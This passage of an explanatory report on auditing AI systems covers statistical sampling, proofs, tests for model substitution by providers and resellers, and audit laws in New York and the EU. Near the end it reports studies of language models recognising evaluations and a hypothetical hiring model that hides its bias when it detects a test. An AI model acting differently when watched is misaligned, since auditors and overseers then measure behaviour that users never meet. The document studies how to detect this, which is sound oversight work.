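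Luck and colleagues examined nine recent schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They rated *FairProof* and *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* as resistant, but both need checks to continue while the model is in use. They propose making the provider commit to its model before it sees any test data, and drawing the data independently of the model. The auditor can't safely reuse that data in a later audit if the provider has learned much of it. Random sampling needs the same precaution.

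How much a proof establishes also depends on where its inputs come from. Biswas and colleagues point out that when several auditors pool their counts, a proof can show that each auditor's report has the right form and that the combined gap follows from the reports, but not that the counts came from the model.

A regulator's choice between zero-knowledge proofs and hidden queries depends largely on what it can make the provider do. Zero-knowledge proofs require the provider to run its model, or calculations on its parameters, inside a cryptographic protocol. Hidden queries work with any model and require only a table of answers, but their protection depends on the number and quality of the canaries.

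### Gaming a measure with true answers

Neither proofs nor hidden queries address conduct like Meta's in Japan, where regulators saw accurate information. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied a related problem in audits of recommender systems, the programs that choose what social media users see. Suppose a regulator scores each recommended post with an automatic harm detector and limits the average score. A platform can lower its average by replacing a harmful post with a paraphrase that the detector misses. Users then see equally harmful content, even though every number in the audit is correct.

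Burnat and Davidson fix this by grouping posts that mean the same thing and giving every post in a group the highest score any of them receives. Swapping a post for another in its group then doesn't change the average. They proved that this is the smallest increase in scores that treats equivalent posts alike without lowering any post's score.

A test of the idea used an invented catalogue of four harmless posts and three harmful ones. Each harmful post had an original and a disguised version, and one of them scored 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in disguise. With the average score limited to 0.20 and the scores uncorrected, the platform's most profitable choice was to show everyone that disguised post, so 100% of the recommendations were harmful. The correction raised the disguised version's score to 0.95. The platform then had to show mostly harmless posts, and the harmful share fell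 to 7.4%.

The corrected score also gives an upper limit on the share of recommendations that are harmful. The lowest corrected score of any harmful post in the catalogue was 0.85, so an average of 0.20 means that this share can be at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, whatever the platform chooses to show.

This limit depends on the auditor's list of equivalent posts, so it doesn't cover a platform that generates paraphrases outside the list. The tests didn't involve a real recommender system. Labelling errors are also a serious weakness. If the auditor has wrongly marked even one harmful post as harmless, the platform can recommend it to everyone, because the platform controls how often each post appears.

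## Whether the audited model is the deployed one

A regulator who estimates a lender's gap to within 0.05 can apply that estimate to the decisions customers receive only under certain assumptions. The lender must use one fixed model for both the auditor's queries and customers' applications, and that model must always give the same answer to the same application. The auditor must also know who applies and be able to read every answer as a decision. Real systems often break these assumptions, and most of the resulting errors do not shrink as the sample grows.

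| Assumption | One way it fails | Largest error this adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | A share w of customers' requests goes to another model | w × the difference between the two models' gaps |
| Repeatable answers | The model answers partly at random | None for random sampling |
| Known population | A share v of each group's sample comes from the wrong people | 2v |
| Usable answers | A share u of the answers in each group can't be read as decisions | u |
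| Same system for auditor and users | The provider gives the auditor a different model | No limit |

### One fixed model

In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, and these servers gave worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

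Suppose a lender's main model has a gap of 0.4, and a similar error sends 16% of applications, regardless of group, to an older model with no gap. The gap across all customers is 0.84 × 0.4, or 0.336. An auditor who spreads random queries over the same period estimates this average correctly. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again. If the lender's routing is also sticky, an auditor who sends every application in one session will measure a gap of about 0.4 or about 0. The usual formulas are for independent queries, but 2,952 queries sent this way sample the routing only once.

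Providers also replace models without telling users. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests for particular models) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. If endpoints kept changing at this rate, about 93% would change within a year. These were inexpensive language-model services, so a bank's credit model may change far less often.

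If the model changes halfway through an audit, random sampling gives an average of the old and new gaps, but methods that narrow a version space can fail completely. Suppose the lender approves applicant 7, then moves its cut-off from 7 to 9 and refuses applicant 8. No income cut-off fits both answers, so the version space is empty and the auditor at least knows that something is wrong.

### Repeatable answers

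Language models normally pick each word at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, but the outputs of commercial interfaces still vary, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. In one test, according to a forum summary of that work, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different completions. The outputs vary because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on the load. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 runs gave the same completion.

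Let p(x) be the probability that a model approves applicant x. If the auditor draws n people from a group and queries the model R times on each, the variance of the estimated approval rate is

(1/n) × (Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/R)

The first term comes from differences between people and the second from randomness in the answers. When R is 1, the two add up to r(1 − r) for a group with approval rate r, which is also the variance for a deterministic model. The sample sizes for random sampling therefore stay the same, provided the answers are independent.

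Querying the same person repeatedly usually wastes queries. Suppose the model approves each person in half of a group with probability 0.9 and each person in the other half with probability 0.1. Querying 1,000 people once each gives an estimated approval rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Querying 200 people five times each gives a standard error of 3.0 points, about the same as querying 281 people once each. Repetition helps only when there are few people to query. In a subgroup of 30, it can reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to no lower than 7.3.

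Other uses of repeated answers are less robust. In this example, two identical applications get different decisions 18% of the time, so a matched pair with different decisions no longer proves that the model treats the two people differently. An auditor who resubmits a 500-person audit set to check for a switched model should expect about 90 changed answers even if the lender has changed nothing.

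### The right people and usable answers

If 5% of each group's sample consists of people who would never apply, including them can raise one group's estimated rate by 0.05 and lower the other's by the same amount. The estimated gap is then off by as much as 0.1, even with a sample of a million people. Mistakes about group membership tend to make a gap look smaller. If the groups are equally large and the auditor puts a random 10% of each into the wrong one, a true gap of 0.4 appears as 0.32.

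Language models make the population harder to define, because people can type anything. *Audit Me If You Can* warns that hand-written test templates may not resemble real use, and that its bounds apply only to the measure and texts audited, at the time of the audit. Records from the provider are not always a safe substitute. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues cite cases where platforms gave researchers data that contained errors or did not reflect what users saw.

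Some queries return no decision. A loan form may reject an invented applicant's income as impossible, and a language model may refuse to rate a CV or ignore the requested format. Suppose this happens with 4% of queries in each group, and the gap in approval rates is 0.10 when the auditor counts these answers as denials. The true gap could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.14, because the model might have approved all of these applicants in one group and none in the other.

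### The same system for auditor and users

Auditors and users can reach different systems without anyone intending it. The Sonnet 4 routing error affected up to 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who sent 2,952 requests through Google would almost certainly have missed it.

Other cases look more deliberate. Resellers offer access to well-known language models at lower prices or in countries that the official providers do not serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to chosen prompts. Eleven failed this test, and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On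 a set of medical questions, one Google model scored about 84% through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers.

A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but does not prove it, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. Even so, anyone who audits a model through a reseller may publish a finding about the wrong model. An endpoint that passes a fingerprint check could also serve a different model the next day.

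### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

An auditor can compare the interface under audit with a trusted copy of the model or with the one that customers use. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The auditor collects completions of the same prompts from both sources, then counts how often two completions have the same token in the same position. The test statistic is

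(agreement within the first sample) + (agreement within the second) − 2 × (agreement between the samples)

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the trusted model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and the other model 60%. Two answers from the trusted model agree with probability 0.82, two from the other with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The statistic is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, whereas for identical models it would be zero on average. To estimate how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the completions between the samples or draws both samples from the trusted copy.

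The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven differed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

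*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported worse results for the same kind of test. In its experiments, the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%. The test could also find large differences between two copies of the same model running on different software, even at a reputable provider.

The test is especially weak when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If the provider does so for a share ρ of requests, the difference between the two sets of answers is ρ times as large as under full substitution. The statistic squares that difference, so at 10% substitution the statistic is a hundredth as large.

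*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights and uses them to calculate how improbable each response is. Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which tend to make all the responses more or less probable together. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the responses that still look highly improbable. The number of such responses permitted is based on runs of the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

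In one setup, the test flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 responses were improbable. At 10% substitution, about 20 responses come from the substitute, so roughly 8 of those have to be improbable. The test flagged honest endpoints with ordinary settings at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Two older tests, adapted to allow for the same range of settings, never detected it in the cases where the researchers compared them.

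Similar substitutes were harder to detect. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test detected it from short responses 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. For long responses from one deployment of that release, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own instructions to every prompt, although that provider may have been serving the right model.

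*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires a trusted endpoint but not the model's weights. The test asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. It sends five such prompts, 50 times each. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from the trusted endpoint, and a formula combines the five p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to 0.005.

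The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions of one of their 16 models for another. For the four models whose costs they reported, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. These results are for complete substitution. Changing the instructions or settings could again make the test reject the correct model.

The cheapest method checks one endpoint for changes. At temperature zero, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word unless two words are almost equally likely, and then even a tiny change to the model can shift which one it favors. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts that produce these near-ties by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that give different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. For each later check, they send five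 of these prompts three times each.

Three answers to one prompt would be too few to tell whether a model has changed, because if two words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row with probability 25%. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change in their 23-day study only if it lasted at least four days.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Reported performance |
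|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole completions | samples from a trusted copy | 250 | median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models |
| Counting improbable responses | the advertised model's weights | 200 | at least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 cases |
| Comparing choices from short lists | 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint | 250 | over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |
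| Watching for broken ties | earlier answers from the same endpoint | 15 | AUC of 0.9 for telling changed models from unchanged ones |

None of these tests measures a gap between groups. A small update to a model can change its gap a lot, while compressing the model may leave the gap unchanged. If a substitute model answers 10% of queries and a test misses it, the error in the gap is at most a tenth of the difference between the two models' gaps. A substitute whose gap differs by 0.1 therefore changes the average by only 0.01.

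An auditor who cares only about the gap can measure it through both interfaces. Estimating the difference between the two gaps to within 0.05 takes about 1,537 people per group through each interface, or 6,148 queries, using the normal approximation. If the model's answers are repeatable, sending the same people through both interfaces needs far fewer queries. With groups of equal size, 120 matching decisions are enough, as in the earlier check of a lender's copy of its model.

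### When the provider or the model recognises the audit

A provider that wants to treat auditors differently must first recognise them. Godinot and colleagues note that regulatory audits are usually announced or easy to detect. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could spot the unusual prompts of an identity test and pass them to the genuine model. The test of Mei and colleagues is harder to spot because it works with ordinary prompts.

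Language models can also recognise tests by themselves. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than in chats.

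Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reported that the model's output mentioned a possible test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, because recognition doesn't always show in the output. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Both models have since had successors, which may recognise tests more or less often.

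A test being recognised matters to an auditor only if the answers change as a result, and the effect on a sampling guarantee depends on who changes them. If the provider deliberately serves the auditor a separate model, the estimate is accurate for that model but doesn't measure the one customers use, and more queries through the same interface cannot fix this. The auditor needs queries that look like a customer's, or canary queries whose answers came from the public interface.

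If a model has learned in training to behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, the auditor and the users still query the same model, so an identity test will correctly find no difference. The sampling guarantee still holds, but it applies to the auditor's prompts instead of the users'. Suppose a hiring model favours one group by 0.4 in real use and shows no gap when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the audit prompts, the auditor will measure a gap of about 0.08. In principle, the auditor can fix this by sampling real requests and sending them unchanged, as with any other unrepresentative sample.

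### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone can mislead auditors and rarely explain why a model fails. With a model's weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to reveal abilities that prompts miss. Documents and training data help them decide what to test. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports the argument for more access, since suppressing a model's internal activity requires access to its internals.

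Black-box audits have nevertheless found things that providers had not disclosed. The tests that flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints used nothing from the provider except text, as did the tests that found resellers' endpoints failing identity checks. Internal access may improve estimates of gaps between groups less than extra queries do, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, but it can be decisive for detecting manipulated answers.

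Some of the disagreement over access arises because audits have different purposes. Estimating an average over real users requires a representative sample of decisions, which the weights do not contain. Searching for rare or deliberately hidden failures takes far more queries than most auditors can make, so access to the internals helps much more there. But even a regulator with a complete copy of a model doesn't know whether customers' answers come from the same model. To find out, it has to query the customers' interface or require technical proof from the provider, such as a cryptographic proof or an attestation from secure hardware.

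### What the law asks of auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require the auditor to divide the selection rate for each sex and race category by the highest category's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The auditor normally works from records of the tool's past use, so the audit may involve no queries.

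The rules allow test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but they do not define that phrase or require a margin of error. The auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, so with 1,000 applicants, a category of only 20 people could count. If the comparison group's selection rate is exactly 50% and the tool also selects half of the small category on average, chance alone will put the ratio of the small category's rate to the comparison group's below 80% about 13% of the time. If the tool selects only 35% of the small category on average, the ratio will still be 80% or more about 40% of the time.

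Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The law applies only to tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell how many of the other employers broke it. The New York State Comptroller reported in 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

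The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors more access. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Article 40 lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks. The Commission's 2024 rules for the annual audits call for a "reasonable level of assurance" but do not specify a tolerance or a failure probability for it.

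Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, not to a lender with its own small credit model. Article 92 does not set an error bound either.

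*Audit Me If You Can* suggests reporting an interval and finding a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. A regulator could add this rule without changing what auditors measure. The rule protects compliant providers, but it also lets a provider with a small violation pass whenever the sample is too small, so the regulator would also have to set a maximum interval width.

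The same applies to the safety scores that Burnat and Davidson say UK and EU regulators increasingly treat as evidence of compliance. Their limit on harmful recommendations does not account for sampling error. In their example, the limit would rise from 23.5% to 25.9% if the regulator had estimated the average score to within 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, that estimate would require 4,612 randomly chosen recommendations at 95% confidence.
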